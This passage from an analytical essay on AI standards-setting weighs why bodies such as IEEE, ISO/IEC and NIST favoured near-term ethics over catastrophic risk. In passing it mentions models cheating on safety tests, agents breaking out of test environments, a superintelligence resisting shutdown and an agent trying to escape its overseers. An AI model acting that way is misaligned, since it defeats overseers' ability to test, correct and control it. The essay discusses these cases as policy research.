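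Later events partly support this advice. The best example is Gealy, a single engineer from a small non-profit who, as Z/Yen notes, now has a leading part in three projects at SC 42 and JTC 21. The Partnership on AI did become a liaison, as did the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. MLCommons is now helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to applying 42001, and wants companies to run benchmarks throughout a system's life, not only before release. INCITS 594 is an attempt at the last route on the list, since it draws on processes that developers worked out for themselves.

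Other events are less encouraging. IEEE's fail-safe standard, which Cihon singled out as relevant to long-term risk, was published five years later and covered conventional reliability engineering. Gealy joined JTC 21 but could not change what the Commission had asked for. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had already followed something like Cihon's advice at IEEE in 2016, with little result. Joining a committee seems to be useful mainly when the committee can choose its subjects and someone stays long enough to finish the text.

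It is hard to say what would have happened if dozens of safety researchers had joined in 2019. The centres that wrote to NIST that year did engage with the subject, and researchers at one of them, in Berkeley, later wrote the profile that adds catastrophic risks to NIST's framework. But the profile never went through a standards body. The safety institutes, the Code of Practice and the companies' own frameworks developed faster outside the formal system than Cihon's route would have allowed.

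### The case for concentrating on present harms

The committee behind IEEE's 2016 chapter drew its examples largely from systems that learn from rewards, and it worried about designs produced by brute-force search. The models that later caused concern learned mostly by predicting text. If IEEE had published the chapter as a certifiable standard in 2019, a developer today might still be displaying a certificate for precautions against the wrong kind of system, because IEEE standards can stay active for ten years.

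The most serious argument for the near-term focus is that a standard written before experts know what works can fix a poor method in place, particularly once regulators cite it and auditors sell services based on it. This argument doesn't assume that catastrophe is impossible. Engineers take a standard to mean that experts have agreed on how to do something, and the public may take it to mean that someone has dealt with the danger. The tests are still unreliable, as AISI's trouble with cheating models showed, so a pass mark based on them could be worse than none.

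Roberts and Ziosi reached a similar conclusion from their interviews. They thought standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and partner with faster organisations that write detailed specifications for the newest ones. They considered letting new organisations take over altogether, as happened with the internet. But companies needed internet standards to connect their networks, and they have less reason to agree on safety rules that mainly protect other people. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that ISO could simply speed up, because its standards get much of their credibility from its careful procedure.

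The case study was bias in language models, which researchers have studied for many more years than loss of control. If standards bodies struggle with bias, they are likely to do worse with a system that evades its operators.

Another argument concerns which causes get attention. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, calls the future existence of general AI a "speculative assumption" and objects to the idea that technology inevitably progresses towards it. The group says that the schools of thought behind this idea already have powerful supporters and "outsized resources". On this view, standards committees were one of the few places where a person harmed by a benefits algorithm might be heard, and it would have been wrong to turn the committees over to a better-funded cause.

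The reply is that much of this counts against writing bad standards on catastrophic risk, not against working on the subject. A committee can define terms, specify what an incident report should contain, or describe how to isolate a system during tests without claiming to know how dangerous the system is. IEEE could also have issued a trial-use standard in 2019, which would have limited the damage from a mistake because such standards are short-lived.

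IEEE took seven years to produce its fail-safe standard, and a full ISO standard can easily take more than three, so a committee that starts only when the science has settled will publish long after developers need the advice. This delay is tolerable for most products, because people learn from accidents and revise the standard, but much less so if one accident could kill a great many people.

Leaving catastrophic risk out of standards can also give false assurance. A frontier developer can already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a customer may well take it to mean that someone has checked the model for dangerous abilities.

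The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* offers a sensible way to decide when to start ethical work on a future technology. It defends such work within a "technological horizon", the possible worlds people can reliably foresee from present capabilities and institutions. In 2016 superintelligence was probably beyond that horizon, and IEEE's volunteers could reasonably disagree about whether to write rules for it. By the end of 2023 AI help with weapons was clearly within it, and by 2026 so were agents that break out of their test environments. The case for the near-term focus is therefore strong for the years before ChatGPT. It is still a strong case against setting numerical thresholds in standards, but it no longer justifies standards bodies having almost nothing on catastrophic risk.

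### Is the division itself a mistake?

Several researchers object to the contrast between near-term and long-term concerns. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of problems are closely connected. Policies and working relationships developed for today's systems could shape how people handle more powerful ones, and people who work on present harms could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who look further ahead. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was a poor use of attention.

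Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that people use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term on one of these questions and long-term on another.

| | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that helps make a pathogen | Superintelligence that resists shutdown |
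|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing | Existing or close to it | Far more advanced |
| Impacts | Immediate, though inequality may last for generations | Immediate | Further off, and perhaps permanent |
| Certainty | Well documented | Partly tested | Speculative |
| Extremity | Serious for many individuals | Mass casualties | Possibly everyone |

The chatbot's capabilities and impacts are near-term, and it resembles long-term risks only in how extreme it is. A committee that thinks of catastrophe as something distant involving superintelligence will overlook it. Something like this may have happened in the early debate. Winfield treated bioterrorism and dangerous AI as competing concerns in 2014, and two years later IEEE's superintelligence committee wrote almost nothing about misuse.

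The four questions also show that organisations left out catastrophic risk for different reasons. NIST and the Commission mainly wanted certainty. NIST excluded speculative risks, and the Commission asked for consolidated findings. Winfield objected to imagining capabilities far beyond those of existing machines. The main gap in the ISO/IEC risk standards is their treatment of extreme harms, because each organisation decides how much weight to give to the deaths of people outside it.

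Stix and Maas thought the two camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it. Such agreements are useful when a practical problem is urgent and nobody can resolve the underlying dispute soon. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Stix and Maas also warned that a perceived split can become real if policymakers start to treat the researchers as interest groups competing for their time.

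Members of a standards committee vote on a text, so they should be able to agree on one without sharing a philosophy. A trade union might support a standard on reporting AI incidents because it protects workers, and SaferAI might support it because small failures can be early signs of large ones. Standards on fail-safe design, information security and human oversight could attract similar coalitions.

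In many cases, standards bodies didn't face a choice between near-term ethics and catastrophic risk, which weakens the question of why they chose the former. Most of SC 42's work fits neither label, and some of the general documents would reduce both kinds of harm. The "near-term ethics" label fits IEEE's early programme much better.

But the overlap ends when a committee has to decide how demanding a measure should be. Overseeing a benefits system may need only a stop button and a trained clerk, while overseeing an agent that might try to escape would also need isolation, constant monitoring and much stricter tests. These additions cost much more, and members who don't believe in the danger have little reason to vote for them.
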